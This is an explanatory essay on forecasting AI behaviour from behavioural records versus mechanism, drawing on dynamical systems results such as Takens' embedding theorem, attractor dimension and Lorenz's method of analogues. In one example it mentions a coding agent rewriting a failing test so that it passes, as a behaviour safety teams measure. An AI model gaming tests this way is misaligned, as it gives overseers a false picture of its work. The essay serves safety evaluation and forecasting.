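# Data-driven and mechanistic prediction of AI behaviour, and what dynamical systems show about the limits of forecasting from observation

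## What is the difference between predicting a system from data and from its mechanism?

A data-driven model predicts a system's behaviour from records of its past behaviour, without describing how the system produces it. A mechanistic model derives the behaviour from the system's parts and the rules by which they interact. Astronomers and weather forecasters have long used both. The choice now matters for artificial intelligence because developers have to judge before release how a system will behave with users, and much of their evidence is records of earlier runs. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose state changes over time according to a rule, provides exact results on the limits of prediction from such records.

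An observer can forecast the motion of a clock pendulum from data, without using any knowledge of gravity. Suppose the pendulum is a weight on a one-metre rod that swings a few degrees to either side. The observer films it for an hour and records its angle every tenth of a second. To predict the next second, the observer searches the record for an analogue, an earlier moment when the pendulum was at nearly the same angle and moving in the same direction at nearly the same speed, and reads off what came next.

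The mechanistic forecast starts from Newton's laws. For a rod of length ℓ, gravitational acceleration g and angle θ, they give the angular acceleration:

θ″ = −(g/ℓ) sin θ

For small swings sin θ nearly equals θ, and the equation then has a simple solution:

θ(t) = θ(0) cos ωt + (θ′(0)/ω) sin ωt, with ω = √(g/ℓ)

The solution gives the pendulum's angle at any later time from its starting angle and starting speed. One full swing takes 2π/ω, about 2.0 seconds. *Prediction and Inference* (Gammaitoni and Vulpiani, 2024) uses the same solution, for a mass on a spring, as its example of prediction with a working theory.

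While the clock runs as it did during the filming, the two forecasts agree. The table may even be more accurate, since it reflects air drag and the push of the clockwork, which the equation leaves out. If someone shortens the rod to 25 centimetres, changing one number in the equation gives a swing of about 1.0 second, but the table has no rows for a rod that short. Mechanistic models also have limits. A pendulum released from the horizontal takes about 18% longer per swing than the small-swing formula predicts. But we can tell in advance from the full equation that the formula becomes less accurate as the difference between sin θ and θ grows.

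### The vocabulary of dynamical systems

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that, together with its rule of change, determines what it does next, or the probabilities of what it does next. For an ideal pendulum, the state is the angle and the angular velocity. An observable is a quantity computed from the state that an outsider can record, such as the angle alone. Recording more numbers does not necessarily capture the state. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* that one small colour video frame of a pendulum holds 49,152 values but does not determine the pendulum's velocity, which can be estimated from two successive frames. Their neural network used pairs of frames to predict the pairs that followed for nine systems, including a lava lamp and a flame. Takens' embedding theorem (1981) gives conditions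 under which past observations can substitute for a hidden state.

A deterministic rule always takes a given state to the same next state, while under a random rule the current state determines only the probability of each possible next state, as the position on the board does in a game played with dice.

Many systems end up behaving the same way from different starting conditions. A clock pendulum, for example, settles into the same swing after a gentle push or a firmer one, and that swing traces a closed loop on a graph of angle against velocity. The loop is the pendulum's attractor, the set of states the system settles into. The attractor dimension is the effective number of independent quantities needed to locate the state on the attractor. It is one for the loop, because knowing how far the pendulum is through its cycle is enough to locate its state.

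An attractor's dimension can be a fraction, and it can be much smaller than the number of variables in the equations. In *The prediction of future from the past*, Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) simulated a toy atmosphere and found an attractor dimension of about 6.6 with 20 variables and 3.1 with 21. They chose these settings as an exception to the usual pattern, in which the dimension rises with the number of variables.

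Chaos means that two nearly equal states move apart exponentially. A double pendulum, with a second arm hung from the end of the first, can do this. Release it twice from what looks like the same position and the two motions soon have little in common. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the rate. A small initial error δ(0) grows roughly as

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) e^(λt)

so a forecast that tolerates an error of Δ lasts for a time of about

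T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ(0))

In a chaotic system, the length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 2.3/λ, where λ is the exponential growth rate of small errors, however good the measurement already was. A chaotic system can still be predictable for long enough to be useful. The Solar System is chaotic, but errors there take around five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead.

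### The claim that data make theory unnecessary

*The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), an essay by the then editor of Wired, is the best-known case for relying on data alone. Anderson argued that with enough data, "Correlation is enough", and scientists could stop building models and let algorithms find the patterns. One of his examples was Google, which ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links without explaining why one page was better than another. Another was the geneticist Craig Venter, who had found thousands of unknown species by sequencing DNA from seawater but could say almost nothing about what they looked like or how they lived.

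Anderson also quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that one could increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denied having said this and called it silly. He added that Anderson had later told him, "I was going for a reaction." So it is not clear that anyone, including Anderson, believed the strong version of the claim. Milder versions did spread. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), many researchers took the success of machine prediction as a reason to reform their methods, and only the more extreme voices expected theory to disappear. Applied to AI, the strong claim would be that with enough records of what a model has done, one doesn't need to know how it works.

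*Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) is the physicists' most direct reply to advocates of forecasting from data alone. Hosni and Vulpiani argue that this approach relies on two assumptions its advocates seldom state. The first is that similar situations lead to similar outcomes, and the second is that a system will keep behaving as it has. Even if both hold and the forecaster can measure the complete state perfectly, they must still find an analogue, a past state close to the present one, and the length of record needed to contain one grows exponentially with the attractor dimension. Hosni and Vulpiani grant that tide tables compiled from past records work well, which they attribute to the small number of independent quantities that drive the tides.

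Hosni and Vulpiani recommend a mixture of theory and data rather than simply solving the exact equations. Their main example is the weather. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson used the exact equations to compute a six-hour forecast for 20 May 1910. The result was poor because the equations also described fast waves in the air that have no bearing on the weather, and these spoiled the calculation. Decades later, Jule Charney and John von Neumann made numerical forecasting work with simplified "effective equations", which drop the fast waves and keep the slow motions that forecasters care about. Hosni and Vulpiani's argument against using data alone is strongest when the method is a plain search for analogues. It applies less clearly to a neural network that generalises between past cases, and their calculation does not show what such a network can do.

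### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. What these operations compute depends on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. Training adjusts the weights step by step, first to improve the network's predictions of text and then to improve the scores its answers get from people or automatic graders. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

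Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the stretch of text that the network can take as input at one time, and it may hold the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. From all this the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

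p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the odds favour the higher one by 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and by 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5.

The program then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the network again for the next one. It repeats this several hundred times to produce a page of text. Because each token becomes part of the input for later ones, a different token near the start can lead to a different page.

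Developers also connect models to tools. When a model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as to run code or fetch a web page, the surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the context. A model that works through a task in this kind of loop is an agent. Deployment means putting the model into use with particular instructions, tools and filters, and with user inputs that nobody tested beforehand. Developers usually want to forecast the behaviour of this whole system, and the weights are only one part of it.

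### Why AI is an odd case

Biologists do not have the complete equations of a cell, and meteorologists cannot measure every parcel of air. AI developers face neither limit, because they have every weight of their own models and can log every operation. Anyone else can do the same for models with published weights. But a person cannot tell by reading the weights whether a model will, for example, agree with a user who is wrong.

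Data-driven prediction lacks a short description of the system. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the contrasting example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's theory, which accounts for the nerve impulse with four variables. A person can hold that theory in mind and work out what would happen if something changed. Training does not limit a neural network to so few variables. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes chess engines similarly, saying their play is spread over millions of parameters that do not match the concepts human players use.

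Knowing a system's equations does not guarantee a forecast. *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2020) discusses a simple rule: take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part. Each step doubles any error in the starting value, so forecasting one step further requires one more binary digit of precision at the start. All the detail in this example is in the starting value, whereas most of the detail in a language model is in the rule, which has hundreds of billions of weights, while the input may be a ten-word question. Richardson's case may be a closer parallel, because he had the right equations for the weather but at the wrong level of detail. Nobody has yet found effective equations for a large language model, though interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, is partly a search for them.

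Anyone with a model's weights can compute its exact next-token probabilities for a given input, but the result covers only that input. This is like releasing a pendulum from one angle and watching it, whereas the pendulum formula covers every small starting angle. Running a model on many inputs and counting the results, known as input sampling, produces behavioural data, so it counts as a data-driven method even when the person doing it has all the weights.

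### Three things to forecast

People often disagree about whether AI is predictable because they have different forecasts in mind. Some may want to predict a particular output, such as the exact reply to a prompt, which is like predicting whether it will rain at noon next Tuesday. Token sampling limits how accurate such forecasts can be. If a model gives each of two openings a probability of one half, nobody can predict the right one more than half the time without access to the random draw.

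A safety team more often wants the rate of a behaviour under familiar conditions, such as the share of coding sessions in which an agent rewrites a failing test to make it pass. Rates can be predictable even when single events are not. Hosni and Vulpiani note that nobody can compute the detailed motion of a turbulent fluid for long, but its averages and statistical features agree with the equations. Counting is often enough to predict a rate. In Norvig's example, if a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses, we can forecast a 51.3% chance of heads on the next toss. He points out that even this forecast depends on a theory that the future will be like the past and that nothing else in the room affects the coin. For an AI system, the equivalent assumption is that the tested inputs resemble the ones users will send.

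Prediction from data assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the data. This assumption fails when an agent gets a new tool, or works for days after tests that lasted minutes. Past accuracy is then weak evidence of future accuracy, because a model can predict well without capturing the mechanism. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million sequences of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

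New conditions often come from an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and replaces the process that used to determine it. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) uses a drug and blood pressure to explain the difference between observing a variable and setting it. The expected pressure of patients who happen to take the drug, written P(Y | X = x), can be learned from records and checked against further records of the same kind. The expected pressure of patients whom a doctor gives the drug, P(Y | do(X = x)), generally cannot be learned or checked this way, because people who take the drug on their own may differ from everyone else. In the paper's simulated data, the drug lowered blood pressure, but the best-fitting of the statistical models compared predicted that a higher dose would raise it.

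## What does Takens' theorem prove?

Two successive readings of a pendulum's angle give its velocity, which a single reading leaves out. In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved that, for a very wide class of deterministic systems, several successive values of one observable can likewise stand in for all the unrecorded variables.

### The statement

Let the possible states of a system form a compact manifold M of dimension d. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent, and compact means, roughly, that it is finite in extent with no points missing. A closed loop has d = 1 and the surface of a ball has d = 2. A rule T takes each state s to the state one sampling interval later. T must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so every state has exactly one predecessor as well as one successor. The observable h, which assigns a number to each state, must also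 be smooth. The delay map collects 2d + 1 successive values of it:

Φ(s) = (h(s), h(Ts), h(T²s), …, h(T^(2d)s))

Takens proved that for a generic choice of T and h, the map Φ is an embedding of M. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) restates the result in nearly this form. An embedding is one-to-one, so no two states share a delay vector, and both the map and its inverse are smooth. It can bend and stretch M, but it cannot tear it, crease it or make it cross itself.

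This is what makes forecasting possible. If each delay vector belongs to only one state, it has only one possible successor, and the rule that leads from one delay vector to the next is

G = Φ ∘ T ∘ Φ⁻¹

G recovers the hidden state from a delay vector, advances it one step under T, and applies the delay map again. A forecaster who knows neither T nor the state can still estimate G by looking up what followed similar delay vectors in the record. In practice, people build the vector from the present value and earlier ones. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2025) point out in *LETS Forecast* that this only means taking s to be the oldest state in the window.

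"Generic" here means that the pairs (T, h) that work form an open and dense set. A small enough change to a working pair leaves it working, and every failing pair has working pairs arbitrarily close to it. So the theorem does not prove that any particular observable works.

### Why twice the dimension plus one

The shadow of a bent loop of wire may cross itself, and moving the wire slightly only shifts the crossing. In three-dimensional space, a slight nudge separates two strands that touch. In general, sets of dimensions a and b in an m-dimensional space typically meet in a set of dimension a + b − m, and typically miss each other if that number is negative. A delay map fails when the images of two separate pieces of M, each of dimension d, meet. These images typically miss each other when m is greater than 2d, so the smallest suitable m is 2d + 1, which is three values for a loop.

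Sauer (2006), in *Attractor Reconstruction I*, gives a version of the argument that also works for fractals. Cover the attractor with small boxes of side ε. This takes about ε^(−d) boxes, which makes about ε^(−2d) pairs. A random adjustment to the m measurements makes the images of a given pair collide with probability of about ε^m, so the expected number of collisions is roughly

ε^(−2d) × ε^m = ε^(m−2d)

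For an attractor of dimension 2.06 and boxes of side 0.01, the expected number of collisions is about 0.02 with five measurements and about 1.7 with four, ignoring constant factors. As the boxes shrink, this number falls towards zero with five measurements but grows with four.

Sauer also illustrates the rule on a line, where m = 1. Removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever, leaves a set of dimension 0.63. The dimensions of two copies add up to 1.26, which is more than 1, and the copies overlap for every shift up to the length of the original interval. Removing the middle three-fifths each time instead leaves a set of dimension 0.43. The dimensions of two copies then add up to 0.86, which is less than 1, and for almost every shift the copies do not overlap.

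All this assumes m independent measurements, as in a theorem that Hassler Whitney proved in 1936. Takens had to show that delayed values of a single observable can replace those measurements, though there are exceptions. If someone photographs a pendulum exactly twice per full swing, and each photograph catches it at the bottom, every recorded position is 0 whether the pendulum was first moving left or right. More photographs at the same interval would not distinguish the two cases. For this reason, versions of the theorem for a fixed system include conditions on its periodic orbits.

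### The extension to fractal attractors

Chaotic systems usually settle onto fractal attractors, which are not manifolds. Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli extended the theorem to such attractors in 1991. They used the box-counting dimension, which is the d in the box argument above, where the number of boxes needed to cover the set grows as ε^(−d). Any whole number of delays greater than 2d is enough for a one-to-one map, so the number that suffices depends on the dimension of the attractor rather than that of the whole state space.

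Their version also holds the system fixed and varies only the observable, as *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) explains. This is closer to the position of a forecaster, who faces one particular system. The theorem requires that, for each period p up to the number of delays, the set of points that repeat with period p has dimension below p/2. This condition rules out awkward samplings like that of the pendulum.

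The 1991 theorem replaced "generic" with a stronger condition, because an open and dense set can still be very small. For example, tiny intervals around every fraction between 0 and 1, with lengths totalling 0.001, form an open and dense set, yet a random number between 0 and 1 has at most a one in a thousand chance of landing in it. *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (2024) notes that experimenters often have little control over what they measure, so they want a result that holds for almost all observables. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli proved such a result. If a polynomial with randomly chosen coefficients is added to any smooth observable, the delay map works with probability one.

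### A worked case: the Lorenz system

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations in 1963 that have become the standard test case:

x′ = σ(y − x)

y′ = x(ρ − z) − y

z′ = xy − βz

Lorenz obtained his equations by drastically simplifying those for convection in a fluid. He kept one component of the fluid's velocity, x, and two of its temperature, y and z (Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues, 2018, *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction*). With the usual values σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3, the system is chaotic. Its attractor has two lobes, like a butterfly's wings, one mostly at positive x and the other mostly at negative x. The state circles one lobe a few times before crossing to the other. The attractor's dimension is about 2.06, so Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli's theorem requires five delays.

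Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, simulated the system and kept only x. One of his delay vectors, with values 0.16 time units apart, is

(x(t), x(t−0.16), x(t−0.32), x(t−0.48), x(t−0.64)) = (7.66, 4.07, 6.26, 12.20, 8.76)

From the oldest value to the newest, x rose from 8.76 to 12.20, fell to 4.07 and has now risen again to 7.66. The state has apparently been circling the positive lobe. At another moment x might equal 7.66 while falling, and the four earlier values would then be different.

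The equations show how a history of x can contain y and z. Rearranging the equations for x′ and y′ gives

y = x + x′/σ

z = ρ − (y + y′)/x

At a different instant in Popovich's run, the hidden state (x, y, z) was (4.111, 6.978, 13.847), and x was increasing at a rate of 28.67, which was itself increasing at 225.4. Then y = 4.111 + 28.67/10 = 6.978. Differentiating the formula for y gives y′ = 28.67 + 225.4/10 = 51.21, and so z = 28 − (6.978 + 51.21)/4.111 = 13.85. Both y and z can therefore be calculated from x, its first two derivatives and the constants. Values of x at nearby times carry much the same information as x and its derivatives, since the differences between them estimate rates of change. A delay vector therefore determines y and z, even if an observer lacks the equations needed to calculate them from it.

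Because calculating z requires dividing by x, small errors in the measured rates produce large errors in z when x is near 0. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) describes the same gradual loss of information.

### Choosing the delays

With perfect data, almost any spacing between the values would work, but *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) reports that with real data the quality of the reconstruction is highly sensitive to the spacing. If the spacing is too short, the values are nearly equal and the delay vectors lie close to a diagonal line. If it is too long, chaos makes the values practically unrelated. A common rule of thumb is a spacing between a tenth and a half of the time the system takes to complete one circuit. Popovich's spacing is roughly a quarter of the time for one circuit of a Lorenz lobe.

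The number of delays is harder to choose, because the forecaster usually doesn't know the attractor dimension. The most common method is the false nearest neighbours algorithm, which Kennel, Brown and Abarbanel introduced in 1992. It starts with vectors of a single value and finds each one's nearest neighbour in the record. It then compares the measurement that follows each vector with the one that follows its neighbour. If these are far apart although the vectors were close, the neighbour is false, meaning the two states looked alike only because the reconstruction had folded the attractor onto itself. The algorithm adds another value to each vector and repeats the test until the share of false neighbours is close to zero.

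For a record of the Lorenz x, the false nearest neighbours algorithm stops at three values. Takens' theorem requires seven, since the full state space has three dimensions, and the fractal version requires five. For a long time nobody had a proof that three were enough, until *On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm* (Śpiewak, 2026) showed that, for a typical observable and a long enough record, the algorithm needs at most three values for the Lorenz system. It can stop below the classical bounds because it allows some different states to share a delay vector. By the counting rule, two pieces of dimension 2.06 in three-dimensional space still meet, but only in a set of dimension about 1.12, a negligible share of the attractor. When a forecast is made, the system therefore has almost no chance of being in a state whose delay vector is ambiguous. Under mild conditions,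 the average of the vectors that followed the closest past ones then converges to the correct next vector at almost every state as the record grows without limit.

Śpiewak's theorems do not cover noisy records or specify how long a record must be. The method can detect only motion that appears in the record. In Śpiewak's extreme example, the system never moves, so the algorithm stops at one value whatever the dimension of the state space.

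### What the delay vectors recover

The result is a smoothly distorted copy of the attractor. Baldovin and colleagues describe it through the properties that a smooth change of variables preserves. These include the attractor's dimension and the Lyapunov exponents, so someone with a good enough record of x can measure how chaotic the whole system is. The record also determines the next value of x, through the rule G.

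A delay map need not preserve distances between states. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) notes that it can send close points far apart and distant points close together. This matters for forecasting from analogues, because similar delay vectors may come from very different states.

The theorem also does not recover the physical variables. If the Lorenz equations are rewritten using Y = 2y in place of y, they look different but produce exactly the same record of x, so no amount of data on x can show whether the hidden variable is y or Y. The theorem does not supply the equations either. Baldovin and colleagues report that finding a system's equations from data is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for every case, though methods that assume a likely form for the equations have had some success.

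Interventions are a separate difficulty. If someone suddenly resets y during a run, then for the next 0.64 time units the five values of x in the delay vector come from both before and after the reset, and together they don't correspond to any state of the undisturbed system. If someone instead lowers ρ from 28 to 10, the system stops being chaotic and settles at one of two rest points. The old record need not contain any sign of this, because G was the rule for ρ = 28.

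A reconstruction can guide interventions if the data include the effects of interventions. Sauer describes an experiment on the Belousov–Zhabotinskii reaction, a chemical mixture whose composition oscillates. The experimenters recorded one voltage, built delay vectors from it, and adjusted the inflow of chemicals to turn a chaotic oscillation into a regular one. To work out how much to adjust it, they needed measurements of how the reaction responded to a changed inflow, as well as measurements of it running undisturbed.

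### When the observable hides something

The theorem assumes that the system is deterministic and follows one unchanging, smooth, invertible rule. It also assumes that the system's states lie in a bounded set of finite dimension, that the measurements are exact, and that the observable is not one of the exceptions. The Lorenz system meets most of these conditions, but recording z instead of x violates the last one.

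If x and y both switch sign, the equations stay the same, because both sides of the equations for x′ and y′ change sign and the product xy in the equation for z′ does not change. So every trajectory has a mirror image on the other lobe with the same z at every moment, and a record of z is not enough to determine which lobe a trajectory is on. For example, the rest points at the centres of the lobes, which *Separation of periodic orbits in the delay embedded space of chaotic attractors* (2024) gives as (8.485, 8.485, 27) and (−8.485, −8.485, 27), both produce the constant record z = 27.

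Adding delays doesn't help, since the two records are identical at all times. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* makes this point for unobservable systems in general, and interprets it as the observable not being generic in Takens' sense. *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using Delay Differential Analysis* (2020) states that a reconstruction with the right symmetry requires measuring two or more variables.

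The problem is easy to miss because mirror-image states have the same future z, so an observer can still forecast z well from its own past. Good forecasts of the recorded quantity are therefore not evidence that the record determines everything else about the system.

Adding even a small amount of x to the recording, as in z + 0.001x, breaks the symmetry that causes the exception, and the theorem's guarantee can then apply. But an observable that satisfies the theorem can still be nearly useless in practice. Here the recorded values at the two rest points differ by only 0.017, so an instrument with errors of 0.05 would struggle to separate them.

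### Noise

Every real measurement has some error, and the theorem assumes none. *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (2014) reports that practitioners usually compensate by taking more delays than the theorem requires, but this doesn't always work. In *State Space Reconstruction in the Presence of Noise* (1991), Casdagli, Eubank and colleagues worked out how measurement errors grow into forecast errors. When the attractor dimension and the Lyapunov exponents are large enough, the errors grow so much that the record is effectively random however the forecaster combines the delays, even though the system is still deterministic.

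Low-dimensional signals can still be detected in messy data. Sauer's lectures include an experiment in which Richardson, Imhoff, Grigg and Collins stretched pieces of rat skin and recorded when a sensory neuron fired, using the gaps between firings as the observable. When the stretching followed a chaotic signal, forecasts from two to four successive gaps were more accurate than predicting the average gap for several steps ahead in most of the ten neurons. When the stretching was random, they generally were not. One neuron became unpredictable in a trial where it fired so slowly that the chaotic signal could not be predicted from one firing to the next.

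Forecasters can use a similar comparison to check whether a record looks deterministic. Popovich scrambled records to destroy any deterministic rule while keeping their overall rhythms, then measured how much the error of analogue forecasts increased. It rose about 17-fold for the Lorenz system and about fourfold for a recording of a chaotic laser. For monthly sunspot counts it rose only 1.2-fold, although a standard calculation gave the sunspots an attractor dimension of 2.26. A low estimated dimension is therefore not enough to show that the theorem applies.

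### Forcing, change and missing states

Takens assumed a system with no outside influence. Few real systems are isolated in this way, and in 1999 Jaroslav Stark extended the theorem to systems driven by another system. As Sauer states the result, if the driver has a d-dimensional state that evolves by its own deterministic rule, and the driven system has a k-dimensional state, then 2d + 2k + 1 values of an observable on the driven system generically determine the states of both. Seven values are enough for a two-dimensional system driven by a daily cycle, because the cycle is a loop and has dimension one. If the observer also knows the time of day, 2k + 1 = 5 values are enough, because they only have to identify the driven system's state.

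Stark, Broomhead, Davies and Huke proved in 2003 that when a system has random inputs, 2k + 1 values still identify its state for almost every sequence of those inputs. But the delay map is different for each sequence, so the same values can correspond to different states under different sequences. *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms* concludes that the observer has to know the random sequence. For a language model, this would include the draws made in token sampling. Without the sequence, the theorem does not provide a rule that turns past observations into a single forecast.

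A parameter that changes during the recording acts like a driver. If ρ rises and falls with the seasons, Stark's theorem still applies if we treat ρ as part of a larger system, but the reconstruction needs extra delays. If ρ only rises, the combined system never returns to where it has been and has no attractor to reconstruct.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem concerns the map Φ on the whole attractor, but a forecaster has only a finite sample of the attractor. Majeedi and colleagues state that neighbour-based forecasts assume the record covers the reconstructed set well enough that the nearest delay vectors come from similar states. A short Lorenz record may end before the state first crosses to the other lobe. The record then contains no delay vectors from that lobe, so a forecaster who relies on analogues has nothing to match once the state crosses.

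## How much past behaviour does a forecast need?

Takens' theorem shows that delay vectors can replace hidden states, but a forecaster who relies on analogues, or past states similar to the present one, still needs a record long enough to contain them. The length needed depends mainly on the attractor's dimension. Edward Lorenz faced this problem in 1969 when he searched old weather data for pairs of similar days.

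### The method of analogues

Lorenz's method of analogues is the simplest way to forecast a system without knowing its laws. Suppose an observer has recorded the states x(1), x(2), …, x(M) at equal intervals, and x(M) is the present state. Cecconi and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest difference between two states that still counts as a match.
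2. Search the record for a past state x(k) that differs from x(M) by no more than ε. Skip the most recent states, which are close to the present one only because the system has had no time to move away.
3. To forecast T steps ahead, use x(k + T), the state that followed the match by T steps.
4. Stop relying on the forecast once its expected error exceeds what the user can tolerate.

If the search finds several matches, the forecaster can combine what followed each one. In a deterministic system, an exact match would mean that the system was repeating itself, so the forecast would stay right forever. Real matches are approximate, so the method needs similar states to lead to similar outcomes. James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in the nineteenth century that this assumption differs from determinism, which guarantees only that identical states lead to identical outcomes.

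Lorenz used five years of atmospheric data, from 1963 to 1967, at three pressure levels. He compared states from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other, which gave him more than 400,000 pairs. According to *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, the difference between the closest pair was still more than half the average difference.

Lorenz wanted to measure how fast forecast errors grow, so he treated one state of each pair as the other plus a small error. The smallest differences grew by nearly 10% a day. But he realised that poor matches probably move apart more slowly than good ones would, so he could not use these pairs to measure the atmosphere's true Lyapunov exponent.

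### How long the record must be

Good analogues do exist in principle. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a deterministic system of a certain kind, if its states stay within bounds, returns close to almost any starting state infinitely often. The result extends to motion on an attractor. In 1947 the mathematician Mark Kac worked out the average wait. His lemma applies to ergodic systems, in which a single long run samples the whole attractor in the right proportions. If P(A) is the share of its time that the system spends in a region A, and Δt is the interval between observations, the mean time between visits is

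⟨τ(A)⟩ = Δt / P(A)

For example, a system that spends 1% of its time in A will be there for about 100 of every 10,000 observations, so the visits are 100 observations apart on average.

For an analogue search, A is the set of states within ε of the present one. Let L be the typical range of each variable. If the attractor is a line, a stretch of length ε covers a fraction ε/L of it. If it is a square, a patch of side ε covers (ε/L)². In general,

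P(A) ≈ (ε/L)^D

where D is the attractor dimension. The record has to be about as long as the mean return time, so the number of observations it needs is

M ≈ (L/ε)^D

| Attractor dimension | Observations for a 10% match | Observations for a 1% match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^40 |

At one observation per second, a million observations take less than 12 days and a trillion take about 32,000 years. Collecting 10^20 would take over 200 times the age of the universe.

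The formula shows how the required length of record changes with dimension and precision, but it leaves out a constant factor, so the actual length for a given system can be thousands of times larger or smaller. The formula also gives an average over the attractor, and a forecaster who starts from a state the system rarely visits needs a much longer record.

A short record is also unlikely to contain a match by chance. Popovich points out that the chance of at least one match among N observations is at most N times the probability of A. For six dimensions and a 1% match, a million observations give a chance of at most about one in a million, again ignoring the constant.

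### A test on two toy atmospheres

Cecconi and colleagues tested this scaling on their toy atmosphere, a model that Lorenz introduced in 1996. The model has N variables arranged in a ring, like readings of some atmospheric quantity taken around a circle of latitude:

dX(n)/dt = X(n−1)[X(n+1) − X(n−2)] − X(n) + F

The product term couples neighbouring points, the term −X(n) damps the motion, and the constant F drives it. The researchers set F to 5 and compared the versions with 21 and 20 variables, whose attractor dimensions are about 3.1 and 6.6. They picked 1,000 reference states in each version and looked for analogues in records of a thousand to ten million points.

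In the 3.1-dimensional version, a record of 100 points was long enough to contain a match within 1% of the attractor's size. Longer records had a reasonable chance of containing matches within 0.01%. In the 6.6-dimensional version, ten million points were not enough for a 1% match, which Hosni and Vulpiani estimate would take a billion points or more.

These numbers show that the constant can be far from one. With the constant set to one, the formula gives 100^3.1, or about 1.6 million points, for the version that needed 100. The formula is much more accurate for the ratio between the two versions. Raising the dimension by 3.5 should multiply the requirement by 100^3.5, or ten million, which matches the increase from 100 points to a billion.

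Turning the formula around gives the closest match to expect from a record of a given length:

ε ≈ L × M^(−1/D)

Making the record ten times as long reduces the distance to the closest match by a factor of 2.1 when the dimension is 3.1, 1.4 when it is 6.6, and 1.12 when it is 20.

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, found the same pattern across 135 simulated chaotic systems. Their forecasting program finds the stretch of the record that best matches the latest values and copies what came after it. Its one-step error fell as a power of the record length, generally faster for systems with lower-dimensional attractors, as the formula predicts. They also found that some neural networks trained on large collections of time series often forecast by copying in this way. When they do, they need as much data from the system as any other analogue search. One of the networks, Chronos,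 did better than copying when the record was short, so it must also forecast in other ways.

### Why dimension matters before chaos does

Cecconi and colleagues argue that when a forecaster doesn't know the laws of a deterministic system, the attractor dimension limits forecasting more tightly than chaos does. They accept chaos, the usual explanation for why such systems are hard to forecast, when the forecaster knows the laws.

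Putting two formulas together shows why. In a chaotic system, a forecast that tolerates an error of Δ lasts for about (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε). Here the starting error ε is the distance to the closest match in a record of M observations, so the forecast lasts for about

T ≈ (1/λ) [(ln M)/D − ln(L/Δ)]

The forecast time is positive only if M is larger than (L/Δ)^D. With a shorter record, the closest analogue already differs from the present state by more than the tolerated error, so the forecast fails at once, however small λ is. Above that threshold, each tenfold increase in the record extends the forecast by 2.3/(λD), which is 1.15/λ for a two-dimensional attractor and 0.115/λ for a 20-dimensional one.

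Systems without chaos can have the same problem. One example is a set of 20 pendulums whose periods have no simple ratios to one another. To forecast them all by analogue, an observer needs a past moment when every pendulum was near its present point in its swing. At 10% precision, the formula gives 10^20 observations. But an observer who knows that the pendulums do not affect one another needs only a tiny fraction of that number, because they can film each pendulum for a few swings and forecast it separately.

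Cecconi and colleagues extend their conclusion to every method that forecasts by counting how often sequences of states have occurred, without assuming anything about the underlying rule. A method that assumes, for instance, that the rule has a particular mathematical form can need far less data if the assumption is right.

### Weather and El Niño

Forecasting real weather this way would take far more data than anyone could collect. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10^30 years to find two flow patterns over the Northern Hemisphere that match to within observational error. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), an article on a US government climate website, uses his figure to explain why forecasters have largely given up on analogue systems. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani think that the atmosphere's attractor dimension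 is most likely between 1,000 and 10,000. At that dimension, the formula requires at least 10^1000 observations even for a 10% match. Van den Dool's number is much smaller because he counted the independent patterns in the large-scale flow, which leave out most of the atmosphere's detail.

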